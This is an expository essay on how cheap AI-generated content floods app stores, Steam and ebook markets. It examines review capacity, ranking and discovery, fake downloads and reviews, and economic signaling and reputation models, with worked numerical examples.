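An app's usage also depends on how many people have seen it. Suppose 200 people have seen a new timer, 20 installed it, and 12 still use it a month later. An older timer has had a million installations and has kept 200,000 users. A store that judged apps by their number of users would remove the new timer, even though it kept 60 per cent of the people who installed it and the older one kept only 20 per cent. Twenty people are a small sample, but the new timer would still be ahead if its true share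 were 36 per cent, near the bottom of the plausible range.

Apple could allow for this by showing a new app to a minimum number of people before counting its customers, or by judging it on how many customers keep it. The text of the June rule includes neither measure, although the rule applies only to crowded categories and leaves the decision to Apple. Removing a flashlight app with few users does little harm when dozens of others do the same thing. If the rule applied to the whole store, it would also remove apps that a few people depend on, such as a timetable for one rural bus company.

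Sellers can also fake customers. Apple blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025, about 15 per cent of those it processed. If apps had to meet a strict usage threshold to stay in the store, owners of worthless apps would have another reason to buy fake users, and an honest developer with 30 real users might lose their app.

### Can AI reviewers keep up with AI producers?

Apple has responded to the surge by adding automation, giving priority to updates, strengthening its detection of abuse and introducing safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing it. In the spring of 2026, Apple said that a person still reviewed every submission with help from AI tools. Google also combines human reviewers with AI. gHacks' *Google Blocked Over 2.3 Million Risky Android Apps in 2024* (2025) reports that, by early 2025, AI assisted more than 92 per cent of Google's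 human reviews for harmful apps.

As long as a person has to look at each submission, reviewers' time limits how many apps Apple can review. If AI reduces the cost of making an app from $2,000 to $20, keeping review costs in proportion would mean cutting a ten-minute review to six seconds. A person can't judge an app in six seconds, so Apple will have to either let software decide some cases alone or limit the number of submissions.

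Software can handle some cases well. It can run an app to see whether it crashes, compare its code with known malware and check the screenshots against the actual screens. Apple already uses AI to measure how similar apps are and to flag suspicious changes in updates. Deciding whether a new timer app is "meaningfully different" from hundreds of others is harder, because that depends on what people want from a timer.

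Producers can also resubmit a poor app until it is accepted. Suppose an automated reviewer lets through 2 per cent of poor apps, roughly at random. Someone who generates 50 versions of a poor app has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. If the mistakes aren't random, the producer can do even better by finding one weakness and using it in every app. Counting rejections against the developer's account is a better defence than a more accurate reviewer, as long as new accounts are hard to get. Apple closed 193,000 accounts in 2025 and refused 138,000 applications to open one, which suggests that many people try to get new accounts.

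Friedman proposes trusting developers with long, clean records, so that Apple would release their updates immediately and check them afterwards. If that covered half of the 320,000 weekly updates in the earlier example, it would free about 670 reviewers, whom Apple could assign to new apps. Apple already does something similar on the Mac, where it automatically scans apps sold outside its store, usually within minutes. The danger is that fraudsters will buy or steal trusted accounts, as they have done with popular browser extensions. Friedman replies that trust should belong to the developer and lapse when an app changes hands.

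He also points out that review before release works best on developers who are trying to follow the rules, since an app that loads its content from a server can behave differently the day after approval. AI reviewers have their clearest advantage in checking apps after they are approved. Checking all 2.17 million apps in Apple's store once, at ten minutes each, would take 1,575 people nearly six weeks. Software could open every app each week and compare it with the version Apple approved, which was never affordable when people had to do it.

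## Ranking and recommendation

A store that can't inspect every product it accepts can still choose which ones to show. Someone looking for a thriller on Amazon sees a few dozen of its millions of ebooks. If most of those few dozen are decent, the rest of the catalogue does the shopper little harm.

In the earlier congestion example, the store had 60 good games and 1,940 poor ones after the flood, and a shopper who inspected three at random had a 9 per cent chance of finding a good one. Suppose the store now ranks its games so that each good one is 20 times as likely to reach her as each poor one. The 60 good games then count as much as 1,200 poor ones, so the share of good games among those she sees rises from 3 per cent to 1,200/(1,200 + 1,940), or 38 per cent. Her chance of finding at least one good game among three rises to about 76 per cent, even though most of the games she sees are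 still poor.

It is plausible that only 3 per cent of a store's games are good. According to GamesRadar+'s *A terrifying 20,282 games were released on Steam in 2025*, only 608 of that year's games, also 3 per cent, reached 1,000 user reviews, though review counts measure popularity rather than quality. The table shows the shopper's chance of finding a good game in three looks, for the same store and for one with ten times as many poor games.

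| How much likelier a good game is to appear | 60 good, 1,940 poor | 60 good, 19,400 poor |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 9% | 1% |
| 20 times | 76% | 16% |
| 50 times | 94% | 35% |
| 200 times | over 99% | 76% |

A ranking that favours good games 50 to 1 restores the 94 per cent chance shoppers had before the flood. But if generators multiply the number of poor games by ten, the store needs a ranking ten times as strong to give shoppers the same chance. The store's evidence about each title limits how strong the ranking can be.

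### Bestseller charts and bought downloads

Early app stores mostly ranked apps by downloads. *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2021) describes Google's Android store between 2012 and 2014, when its search function was unreliable and shoppers couldn't filter apps by rating. In one survey, 58 per cent of Android users found new apps by browsing the store and 25 per cent through lists such as "most popular". Each category had a bestseller list of the apps with the most downloads over a certain period, and the same apps often stayed on it for a long time.

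A download shows that someone tried an app, not that they liked it, and developers could buy downloads. Some companies rewarded phone users for installing an app, often with coins for another game, and others used automated accounts. Suppose an app gets 5,000 downloads a day and needs 20,000 to enter a chart. Buying the other 15,000 at 30 cents each costs $4,500. If the chart position then brings in 30,000 real users worth 25 cents each, the developer makes a profit of $3,000. The downloads cost the same whether the app is good or poor. In 2011 Apple began rejecting apps that rewarded people for installing other apps, and in February 2012 it warned developers against services that promised a place in its charts.

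Developers could also choose a category where it was easier to rank. Ershov quotes industry advice to pick the one with the least competition, since reaching the top ten there takes fewer downloads.

### Google's new game categories

In March 2014, Google split the six game categories in its Android store into 18. Card and casino games, which had shared a category, got one each, and family games and music games each got their own for the first time. Google left its 24 categories for other apps unchanged, so Ershov could compare games with other apps before and after the split.

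Game downloads rose relative to those of other apps, and they rose more for types of game that had lacked a category than for types, such as racing, that already had one. To isolate the effect of congestion, Ershov compared types of game that had previously shared a category. The store had more card games than casino games, so after the split a casino game competed with fewer others for a visible place than a card game did. Casino games gained more downloads than card games did, as expected if crowding had been hiding them.

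Easier browsing also attracted more games. The number of new games each month rose by 34 per cent relative to other apps, and in the 2021 draft their ratings were lower than before. Developers now had a reason to release games they had expected to lose a little money on, and these are likely to be weaker than games that were already worth making.

The published version, Ershov's *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets* (2024), estimates that congestion cancelled 40 per cent of what users gained from the extra variety. The American Economic Association's summary, *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), estimates that American users would have gained nearly $70 million a year without congestion. The dollar amount comes from a model of demand and is less certain than the rise in entry. Users still gained overall, but even a simple app then cost a few thousand dollars to develop,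 which limited how many developers responded. If a game costs $20 to make, the same improvement in browsing could attract many more developers.

### Facebook's reward for engagement

Google's new categories helped carelessly made games as well as good ones. Facebook tried to help only apps that people responded to. It opened its site to outside apps in May 2007 with few requirements, and the apps spread mainly through invitations and notifications to users' friends, which many developers used to send spam. In September 2007, Facebook set the same message limit for every app. In February 2008, it began setting each app's limit by how often people clicked on its notifications.

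In *The effects of rewarding user engagement*, Claussen, Kretschmer and Mayrhofer collected daily records on 7,784 apps from Facebook's public app directory over the 20 weeks around the change. On a scale of 1 to 5, users rated apps launched after the change about 0.4 points higher on average than apps launched before it. The difference was 0.35 points after adjusting for the type of app and the developer's other apps.

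The average rating could have risen simply because the worst apps stopped appearing. To test this, Claussen and colleagues took the apps from before the change and removed the lowest-rated ones until the average matched the later one. The resulting mix of ratings was quite different from the real one, in which apps rated around 5 had gained share at the expense of every other group. They concluded that developers had started making better apps. The directory also kept growing, from about 2,000 apps in September 2007 to more than 18,000 the following June.

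Part of the jump may come from the way people rated apps. Facebook's directory showed no ratings before February 2008, the month of the rule change, so apps launched earlier had probably missed ratings from their first and keenest users, while new apps could collect them from the first day. Claussen and colleagues found no gradual rise in ratings when they checked, but that check wouldn't detect a sudden change in the same month. Quality also improved surprisingly quickly, within about a week of the announcement, although they point out that Facebook apps were then simple to program.

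They also found that, after the change, an app's rating had more influence on its number of active users, and its total installations had less. This is what Facebook wanted. But clicks on a notification measure curiosity as well as satisfaction, and a developer with a text generator can now try a thousand wordings and keep the one that gets the most clicks.

### Testing titles with no history

A store has no click or sales data for a game that has just been released. It can get some by showing the game to a limited number of people and seeing whether they buy it. Suppose that one in 100 visitors to a good game's page buys the game, but only one in 500 visitors to a poor game's page does. If the store sends 300 visitors to each game and promotes those that sell at least two copies, 80 per cent of good games and 12 per cent of poor ones pass. With 1,000 visitors each and a threshold of six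 copies, 93 per cent of good games and less than 2 per cent of poor ones pass.

A good game is more than 50 times as likely as a poor one to pass the longer test, which is enough to offset the flood of poor games in the example. But testing all 2,000 games takes two million visits, and with ten times as many poor games it would take nearly 20 million. About four of the 60 good games would also fail by chance.

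Valve runs this kind of test in Steam's Discovery Queue, which takes shoppers through a series of game pages one at a time. Chris Zukowski, a marketing consultant for small game developers, surveyed the traffic that 75 games got from the queue. In Aftermath's *Steam Users Worry Good Next Fest Games Are Being Crowded Out*, he explains that most games were shown to shoppers about 25,000 times in their first two days. Games that sold well during the test were then shown more, and the others were shown less.

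The lowest earners in Zukowski's survey did not get the initial 25,000. He attributes this to how few Steam users had added their games to a wishlist, a list of games they may want to buy. He thinks Valve takes a very low number of wishlists before launch as a sign that the developer is inexperienced or is selling shovelware.

Valve gives a different account in *Visibility on Steam*, its Steamworks guide for developers. The guide describes a queue of new releases that gives priority to the games with the fewest views so far. After that, visibility depends mostly on whether people buy and play a game. According to the guide, visits to a game's page and the share of visitors who buy don't affect visibility. Wishlists mostly don't either, although they do for a list of popular upcoming games.

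Both accounts could be partly right. Steam emails people who wishlisted a game when it launches, so games with many wishlists sell more copies on the first day. Valve could therefore reward early sales and still appear to reward wishlists. Zukowski also grouped the games by their eventual earnings, and some of the lowest earners may have earned little because hardly anyone saw them.

Suppose Steam shows new releases to shoppers 50 million times a month. If 2,000 games come out and share these showings equally, each gets 25,000. If 5,250 come out, roughly the number that Steam added in November 2026, each gets about 9,500, which is a much less reliable test of each game. If Valve leaves out the 3,250 games that nobody has wishlisted, the others still get 25,000 each. But the excluded games could include a good one by someone who doesn't know how to advertise.

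### Zukowski's case against worrying

Zukowski told Aftermath that because of this test he was "not worried about an AI shovelware flood". Someone who generates a game a day has no time to attract wishlists for each one, so Steam shows the games to almost nobody and they earn almost nothing.

In January 2026, Zukowski wrote on his blog How To Market A Game (2026) that the flood of new Steam games hadn't happened. He would have expected 40,000 new games in 2025 if it had, but there were only about 20,000. The busiest publisher had released 138 adult visual novels, and he doubted that any had more than one review. Only 22 publishers had released more than two games a month. He added that other thresholds on Steam, such as 10 user reviews or 7,000 wishlists for the list of upcoming games, made mass production pointless.

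Releases then passed 30,000 before the end of 2026, so the lack of exposure hasn't stopped people from releasing games. Some may not know how little exposure they will get, and many lose only the $100 fee and a few days' work. Each game also takes up reviewers' time, however few shoppers see it. Zukowski's argument holds up better as a claim about shoppers. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* (2026) complains at length about generated clutter but agrees that most people never see it, because Steam fills its front page according to their habits, regional trends and discounts.

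Techdirt is less confident and fears that Steam could become an "unnavigable wasteland" unless Valve does more. Neither side has measured how often ordinary shoppers buy a bad generated game.

### Next Fest, where nothing has sold yet

Ranking by sales can't work at Steam Next Fest, because its demos are for games that aren't on sale yet. Valve used to promote trending demos from the first day. Simon Carless, whose company GameDiscoverCo studies how players find games, told Aftermath that studios were exploiting this by releasing demos early and getting influencers to play them. Since late 2024, Valve has shown a more random selection for the first two or three days, then personal recommendations based on what other people have been playing.

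Random display gives unknown games a chance to be seen, but it gives generated games the same chance. GamesRadar+'s *This Steam Next Fest has over 7,000 games so far* (2026) counted 7,017 demos in October 2026, 60 per cent more than in June. If people browsed as much as before, each demo's average exposure during the days of random display fell by nearly 40 per cent.

After the June event, Zukowski surveyed the developers of 119 participating games and published the results on How To Market A Game (2026). He grouped the games by how many wishlists they had beforehand. In every group above 1,000 wishlists, the typical game gained more during the event than in February, despite the record number of entries. Games below 1,000 did worse, and he thinks this was because Valve had adjusted its system to hide junk and the change hid these games too. A few of them still gained as many as 13,000 wishlists.

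Zukowski found no sign that the clutter drove people away, because total impressions across the 119 games peaked on the fourth day, after the random phase. He compares the first two days to the opening act at a concert, which committed fans sit through while everyone else arrives later. However, the survey covers only developers who chose to answer a marketing blog, and their games were probably better promoted than most.

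Courset (2026), in *Steam Next Fest's AI Problems*, takes a gloomier view of the same event, using GameDiscoverCo's figures. The number of demos grew by 66 per cent in a year, but their followers (Steam users who sign up for news about a game) grew by only 22 per cent. A game in the top 10 per cent gained 121 followers, down from 163 a year earlier.

That comparison probably overstates the harm to good games. The top 10 per cent meant about 264 demos in June 2025 and 438 in June 2026, so it now reaches further down the list. Even if every good demo had done as well as before and all the additional ones had been worthless, the top 10 per cent figure would have fallen. Comparing the 264th-best demo in each year would be fairer. Courset's concern about small teams without a marketing budget is better supported, because Zukowski's survey also found that little-known games lost ground.

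Hiding clutter also doesn't protect a good demo from imitation. GamesRadar+ reports that the developer Alliance Arts withdrew *Drunken Goddess Reflux* from the October event because it feared others would copy it, as they had recently copied another game.

### The people who look at unranked games

Valve can't tell which new games people like until someone tries them. Zukowski calls the players who go first the tastemakers, and they put up with the clutter so that others don't have to. One of them, PC Gamer's columnist, goes through the previous week's releases every Monday. He used to enjoy finding strange games there, but he writes that it increasingly feels like a waste of time. Cover art used to help him tell a 99-cent asset flip from a promising small game, and generated art has made that harder.

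Kotaku's *Steam Users Aren't Happy That Steam Next Fest Feels Overrun With AI* (2026) describes players who sorted the February demos by popularity to avoid generated ones, and who admitted that this defeated the purpose of the event. Sorting this way saves each player time, but if everyone did it, unknown games would never get their first players, and Valve would have no evidence that they deserved more players.

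Zukowski's impression figures show that the larger crowd came back later in the week, but not whether the early browsers will return for the next event. A store could recruit early players by paying them in store credit, or it could mix one untested game into every list of popular ones. Few shoppers would notice the one untested game, although shoppers as a group would still have to see more of them as the number of games to test grows.

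### Why known games stay ahead

Popular games get more exposure, which makes them more popular. Suppose two equally good games would each sell ten copies on average in a launch test, but one sells 12 and the other five. If the store promotes only the first, their sales will keep diverging, and a year later the gap will look like a difference in quality.

Zukowski believes much of Steam's automatic promotion starts only after a game has done well. GamesRadar+'s *Steam expert points to the games you never see* reports his estimate that a game needs roughly 250 reviews in one month and about $150,000 in sales over six to nine months. Jacobs (2025), in *Nearly half of the 19,000 games released on Steam this year*, counted 9,327 games out of 19,112 with fewer than ten reviews. Some of those games were surely bad, but the counts don't show how many people ever saw them.

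Before launch, a developer usually has to attract interest from outside the store. How To Market Game's *How games get real visibility* describes how the studio Flippfly promoted *Whisker Squadron: Survivor* by sending a trailer to 40 press outlets, about 300 influencers, and its own 13,000 newsletter subscribers, an audience a first-time developer doesn't have. The game gained 2,794 wishlists in two days, and the Discovery Queue then sent it 7,668 visits within a week.

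A game can still succeed after a slow start, though. How To Market A Game (2025) cites *Peglin*, which attracted little interest for a year until YouTubers discovered its demo and Steam began sending it a lot of traffic. The hide-and-seek game *Meccha Chameleon* sold 7 million copies within about two weeks of its release in June 2026. Its Japanese creator had released several games since late 2024, none nearly as successful, so a store that ranked games by their maker's past sales would have ranked it low.

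In 2026, Valve added a personal calendar of new releases to Steam's home page. Carless (2026), in *How Steam's personal calendar is supercharging pre-launch discovery*, explains that it mostly recommends games that players with similar playing habits have wishlisted. This can help a small game reach the right audience without appearing in the overall charts. *Karjala*, a horror game, doubled its roughly 1,000 wishlists in two days. However, Carless expects most games to gain in proportion to the interest they already had.

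### Faking interest

Once a store ranks by some measure, developers have a reason to inflate it, and some measures cost more to inflate than others. Zukowski reports that Valve's staff told him they don't trust page visits because bots can produce them. A wishlist at least has to come from a Steam account. He suspects that Valve gives more weight to accounts that have bought many games, which would make it expensive to run a large number of convincing bots.

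Reviews are harder to protect. In 2016, Valve stopped counting reviews by people who got the game with a product key, after finding that some developers were giving out keys in return for praise. Its current rule also limits the effect of fake praise, because a game's review score hardly affects its visibility as long as at least 40 per cent of the reviews are positive. But a game with 30 positive reviews out of 100 needs only 17 fake ones to reach that threshold. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews in the United States. The ban gives honest companies a reason to stay away, but it is hard to enforce against anonymous sellers abroad. A text generator can make each fake review read differently, so stores have to rely more on spotting suspicious accounts.

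Wishlists can also become less reliable predictors of sales without any fraud. Carless describes a game that gained 100,000 wishlists but only 1,900 followers in a few weeks around the launch of the calendar. Users could wishlist a game with one click from the front page, and he expects many of them not to buy it at launch. He puts typical first-week sales at 0.11 copies per wishlist, a ratio that may now fall. McFerran (2026), in *There's a Mistaken Belief This Will Actually Convert to Purchases*, likewise quotes a warning that wishlists "can be inflated".

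Sales are the most expensive measure to fake, because developers who buy their own games lose Valve's 30% share. Reaching Zukowski's $150,000 threshold that way would cost $45,000, while adding a game to 7,000 wishlists would cost only the price of the accounts.

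## Signals of quality when production is cheap

Valve trusts sales more than wishlists because sales are more expensive to fake. Shoppers judge unfamiliar books and games in much the same way. A clean, well-edited first chapter suggests that someone spent months on the book, which a careless author wouldn't have done. Such an effort signals quality if sellers of good products can make it and sellers of poor ones can't.

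### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence worked out when this reasoning holds, using education as the example. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

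Workers gain 1 by reaching the threshold *y*\*. Reaching it costs less productive workers *y*\*, so they don't bother if *y*\* is above 1. It costs the others half as much, so they reach it as long as *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education in the example makes nobody more productive.

A signal can still work after it becomes cheaper. If a new tool cut the cost of education to a tenth for both better and worse workers, any threshold between 10 and 20 units would still separate them, though the better workers would have to study ten times as much to distinguish themselves. But if the tool cut the cost to 0.05 per unit for everybody, no threshold would work, because everyone would reach a threshold below 20 and nobody would reach one above it.

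### The signs shoppers used to read

Polished prose used to require skill or a paid editor. A good cover required an illustrator, and a store page with a trailer and matching screenshots took a small studio weeks. A long book took time to write, even if it was bad.

A generator can produce all of these for anyone, and it saves the most effort for people with the least skill. An experienced novelist gains little from help with sentences, while someone who writes badly can skip learning to write well. Good and poor sellers therefore need more similar amounts of effort to produce the signal, and shoppers can't identify better work by demanding more of the signal, such as longer novels.

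Generated text often contains stock phrases that experienced readers recognise, but they are easy to remove. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) reports that the romance author Coral Hart, who drafts her books with AI, has a human proofreader check them for errors and "AI tells". Hart says she has sold more than a million books, so evidently many readers buy them despite the AI drafting.

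Prose is an unusual signal of quality because it's also part of the product. Readers benefit directly if AI turns clumsy sentences into smooth ones. But smooth sentences no longer suggest that the author took care over the plot or, in a guidebook, checked the opening times.

### What happened to the job application letter

The best evidence on how AI affects a written signal comes from the freelance work site Freelancer.com. Employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price bid. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the site added a tool that writes the letter, and employers can't see who has used it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares about 33,000 coding jobs posted before ChatGPT with 28,000 posted afterwards. Together, the jobs drew 2.7 million applications.

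Galdin and Silbert had a language model score cover letters from 0 to 18, giving most weight to whether the writer had engaged with the details of the job. A letter copied from an earlier application earned nothing on that part of the score. They also measured how long freelancers took to apply after opening the job page. Before ChatGPT this averaged only a minute and a half, but freelancers who took longer wrote more specific letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could read the letter but couldn't see how long the applicant had spent.

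| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a freelancer as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among freelancers who got the job | 1.7 percentage points | about zero |

Letters from the site's own tool averaged 11.9 points. Among these letters, the ones that freelancers had spent longer on scored lower, so a letter specific to the job no longer showed that its sender had read the description closely. Letter scores varied more than before, but employers paid less attention to the differences because the scores had stopped predicting good work.

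To estimate how losing cover letters as a signal affects who gets work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of hiring from pre-ChatGPT data and then removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Without letters, employers choose mostly on price, and more able freelancers tend to require higher pay. Country, past ratings and other visible information don't help much, because they explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

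Freelancers' total gains from the market fall by 4 per cent, and their average pay falls by 5 per cent. Employers are slightly better off because the lower pay more than makes up for the weaker work. Most good freelancers stay in the market but win fewer jobs, unlike the good sellers in Akerlof's used-car market, who leave.

The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024. It treats letters as worthless, but a better letter still had more than half its old value to employers. Freelancers also completed jobs almost as often as before. The average winning bid fell by about 5 per cent, as the simulation predicts, but so did bids in general.

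*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that giving applicants access to AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes in judging them. Mistakes might fall if strong applicants had ideas they couldn't express well on their own.

Employers can also use other evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which uses data from the same site, found that they relied more on work histories. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that an employer could hire someone for the first 10 per cent of a job before offering the rest. Both approaches suit freelancers who already have some work, whereas beginners have no history to show.

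The results apply more directly to store pages than to books. A store page, like an application letter, describes work that the buyer hasn't seen yet, whereas the preview of a novel shows the reader some of the work itself.

### When a company sells the imitation

The price sellers charge for AI tools affects who uses them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models people of high or low ability who want an evaluator to think well of them. Each can produce a piece of writing, and better writing takes more effort. Each can also supply a limited amount of evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. AI does the writing but leaves some editing, and it saves less able people more effort. The evaluator can't see who used AI.

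An invented example without work trials shows the main result. Being recognised as able is worth $100 to a writer. By hand, each unit of quality costs a weak writer $10 and a strong writer $6. Strong writers produce 10 units, which costs them $60, because matching that would cost a weak writer the full $100. Then a tool cuts the costs to $4 and $3 a unit. A weak writer can now match 10 units for $40, so strong writers have to produce 25 units, which costs them $75 and would cost a weak writer $100. The evaluator can still tell the two apart, but strong writers pay $15 more for the same recognition.

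A flat subscription can also hide ability altogether. Suppose the tool costs $35 however much people use it, and editing its output costs weak writers $3 per unit of quality and strong writers $2. At 5 units, a weak writer pays $50 with or without the tool and may as well subscribe, while a strong writer spends less by hand, at $30. Each extra unit then costs the weak subscriber $3 and the strong writer working by hand $6, so slightly better writing doesn't show that a writer is strong. To stand out, the strong writer would have to use the tool and go beyond 20 units, at a cost of more than $75.

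If 60 of every 100 writers are strong and everyone produces 5 units, the evaluator gives each writer 60 per cent of the credit, or $60. A strong writer keeps $30 of that after costs, but would keep less than $25 by standing out. Strong writers therefore don't try to stand out, and the evaluator can't tell from the writing who is strong.

According to Vaccari, competition between sellers of identical tools would stop them from charging a fee that hides customers' ability, because it would push the subscription fee to zero and the usage price down to the cost of computing. But a company that must first pay to develop its tool may not enter a market where it would then earn nothing, so the existing seller can go on charging such a fee. More verification can also leave evaluators knowing less. In one of Vaccari's examples, this happens when evaluators have to allow for much more hard evidence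 and the seller switches from serving able customers to serving less able ones.

Several of these results show only that an outcome is possible for some parameter values, and Vaccari doesn't test them on data. In the model, the writing has no value of its own. This is reasonable for an application letter or a trailer, but readers of a novel would benefit from the extra quality. Each person submits only one piece, so the model can't describe someone who uploads hundreds.

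### What a good name is worth

Authors and game developers can rarely offer a supervised trial, but a seller with loyal customers has something to lose by cheating them. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large that loss has to be. Suppose a customer buys one game a year and learns its quality only after paying. A good game costs the seller *c*<sub>H</sub> and a poor one *c*<sub>L</sub>. A seller who cheats earns *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> once and then loses the customer. An honest seller earns *p* − *c*<sub>H</sub> every year, which at an interest rate *r* is worth (1 + *r*)/*r* times as much as a single year's profit. Honesty pays if

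*p* ≥ *c*<sub>H</sub> + *r*(*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>)

In the earlier example of the games market, a good game cost its seller $25 and a poor one $2. With *r* at 0.1, the price has to be at least $27.30 to keep the seller honest. If a generator cuts the cost of the poor game to zero, the minimum rises to $27.50. The increase is only 20 cents because the seller could already save $23 a copy by cheating.

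How long buyers take to notice poor quality matters far more. Shapiro showed that slow or unreliable discovery has the same effect as a higher *r*. In the table, buyers still value a good game at $40.

| When buyers find out that a game is poor | Price needed if a poor game costs $2 | Price needed if it costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | $27.30 | $27.50 |
| After five years | $39.04 | $40.26 |
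| With a one in ten chance each year | $48.00 | $50.00 |

When discovery takes five years, those 20 cents grow to $1.22, enough to push the price above what buyers would pay. Readers of guides to dietary supplements may never learn whether the advice was sound, so reputation may not work for those guides at any price. A flood of titles could slow discovery for other products too, by leaving reviewers less time for each one.

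Buyers have no reason to trust a new seller, who has no customers to lose. In Shapiro's model, the newcomer therefore has to sell its first game at the price of a poor one. On a $25 game, it loses $23 a copy, which it then slowly recovers through a premium of $2.30 a year. If poor games cost nothing to make, the newcomer has to give its first game away.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) derives a similar condition and adds that money a firm can't recover serves as collateral. A studio that has spent three years building its own tools would lose much of that investment if its customers left, while someone with a chatbot subscription would lose almost nothing. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) also finds that higher fixed costs can support higher quality. Cheap production may therefore weaken reputation more than the 20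 cents alone would lead us to expect, because it also leaves new sellers with less to lose.

### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume that a seller who cheats can't return to the same business under a new name, but authors can do so just by choosing another pen name, and developers by opening another account.

If buyers paid $27.30 for any new seller's game, someone could sell them a game that cost $2 a copy to make, then change names and do it again the next year. This would earn $25.30 a copy every year, compared with $2.30 for an honest seller. To make cheating unprofitable, a new name would have to cost at least $23 for every copy sold under the old one, or $5,750 for a game that sells 250 copies. An account that takes $50 worth of trouble to open would deter only people who expect to sell two copies or fewer.

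Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting all new names, but this also hurts honest beginners. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes how newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from those with good reputations. It also discusses free identities that nobody can replace, which would let beginners join easily and keep cheats from starting over. A store would come close to this if it could reliably limit each person to one account and show buyers every title from that account together.

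Pen names have honest uses, and authors have reason to protect a popular one. But a reader who dislikes a book by one of Hart's many pen names can avoid that name and still buy her next book under another.

### Refunds and demos

Offering refunds costs the seller of a poor game more than the seller of a good one, because more buyers ask for their money back. Suppose a poor game sells for $10 when buyers recognise it as poor and $28 when they think it is good. With refunds, passing it off as good earns less than selling it as poor only if more than about 64 per cent of buyers return it. The cost of making the game doesn't affect this comparison, so refunds can still deter sellers from doing this when production is free. They work less well on a $3 ebook, because many disappointed readers won't bother to claim one.

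Time limits also leave gaps. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that a buyer expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one. Steam refunds games played for less than two hours, so a thirty-hour game can go bad in the third hour, after the refund limit has passed. Because Valve's policy covers all games, refunds don't set one developer apart from another, just as Nintendo's seal didn't distinguish between licensed games. The policy still helps newcomers, since players risk less by trying an unknown game. Developers whose games take less than two hours to finish may lose out, because even satisfied players can return them.

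A free demo lets buyers rule out the worst games before paying. Klein and Leffler point out that buyers have to pay a smaller premium for honesty when they can detect more beforehand. In the formula, *c*<sub>L</sub> becomes the cost of the cheapest game that the demo wouldn't expose. If the demo exposes every game that costs less than $15 a copy to make, the price needed falls from $27.30 to $26. The newcomer's loss on the first game falls from $23 a copy to $10, because a buyer who has played the demo will pay $15 for it.

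AI makes it easier to produce a polished first hour for a game that has little more to offer. If a $5 game could have an equally convincing demo, the newcomer's loss would rise to $20 a copy. Developers of long games can reduce this problem by letting players try a later section too. Demos also take work to prepare, and an unknown developer has to persuade people to play them, which is hard at an event as crowded as Steam Next Fest.

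### Price, advertising and publishers

A high price can also signal quality. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) explains that a high price reduces sales, which hurts a low-quality seller more because its lower production cost means it loses more profit on each lost sale. Suppose a good lamp costs $25 to make and a poor one $2, and raising the price from $30 to $40 halves sales from 1,000 to 500. Profit on the good lamp rises from $5,000 to $7,500, while profit on the poor one falls from $28,000 to $19,000, so only the maker of the good lamp benefits from the higher price.

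An extra download costs the seller nothing whether the game is good or poor, and both sellers' income would fall from $30,000 to $20,000. A high price is therefore weak evidence of a digital game's quality, as it was before generative AI. A newcomer who charges one anyway loses sales and the early reviews that an unknown game needs most.

Klein and Leffler explain advertising as another form of collateral. A company that spends heavily on advertising can recover the money only by staying in business, so buyers can take the spending as a sign that it doesn't plan to cheat them. A trailer no longer shows that a company spent much, because it can be generated, but a stand at a trade fair or a large advertising campaign still does. Newcomers have to find the money before their first sale, which favours large companies.

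Publishers can lend a beginner their own reputation. Rasmusen (2012) shows that a firm can use its good name in one market to make its quality credible in another, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. A publisher that sold only ordinary games could cheat on all of them at once, so its gain from cheating would grow along with the future business it lost. But if the publisher also runs a popular online game that earns it an extra $5 a year from each customer, and angry customers would leave that game too, it has more to lose than the $2.30 a year needed to keep it honest. Buyers can then trust its new games even at $25.

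An author or developer has to persuade such a publisher to sign them, then give up a share of the revenue. Publishers reading submissions face the same problem as shoppers, with more at stake if they choose badly, as Hachette found with the mostly AI-written *Shy Girl*. As generated manuscripts multiply, publishers will probably rely more on authors they already know, which would make this route harder for beginners.

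## Labels, detection and human-made certificates

Readers who buy a novel because they trust its publisher are relying on an editor's judgement. Some also want to know whether a person wrote it, and a publisher can be wrong about that. Stores, music services and authors' groups now try to tell buyers by labelling generated work or certifying human work.

Both kinds of mark are labels of origin, which show buyers where a product comes from or how it was made. "Made in Italy" is one such label, and badly made Italian shoes can still carry it. A certificate of quality, such as a restaurant's hygiene grade, means that somebody has inspected the product and found it good enough.

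Nintendo's Seal of Quality was more like a label of origin, because buyers could learn from it who had made the cartridge but not whether the game was good. Nintendo could vouch for the origin because of its lock chip. A store that wants to label generated books has no such chip, so it has to rely on what authors disclose or on detection software, which can be wrong.

Readers rate AI books slightly lower on average, so origin can still be a clue to quality. But a shopper who avoided every book labelled as AI-generated would also miss some good ones.

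### What Steam developers have to disclose

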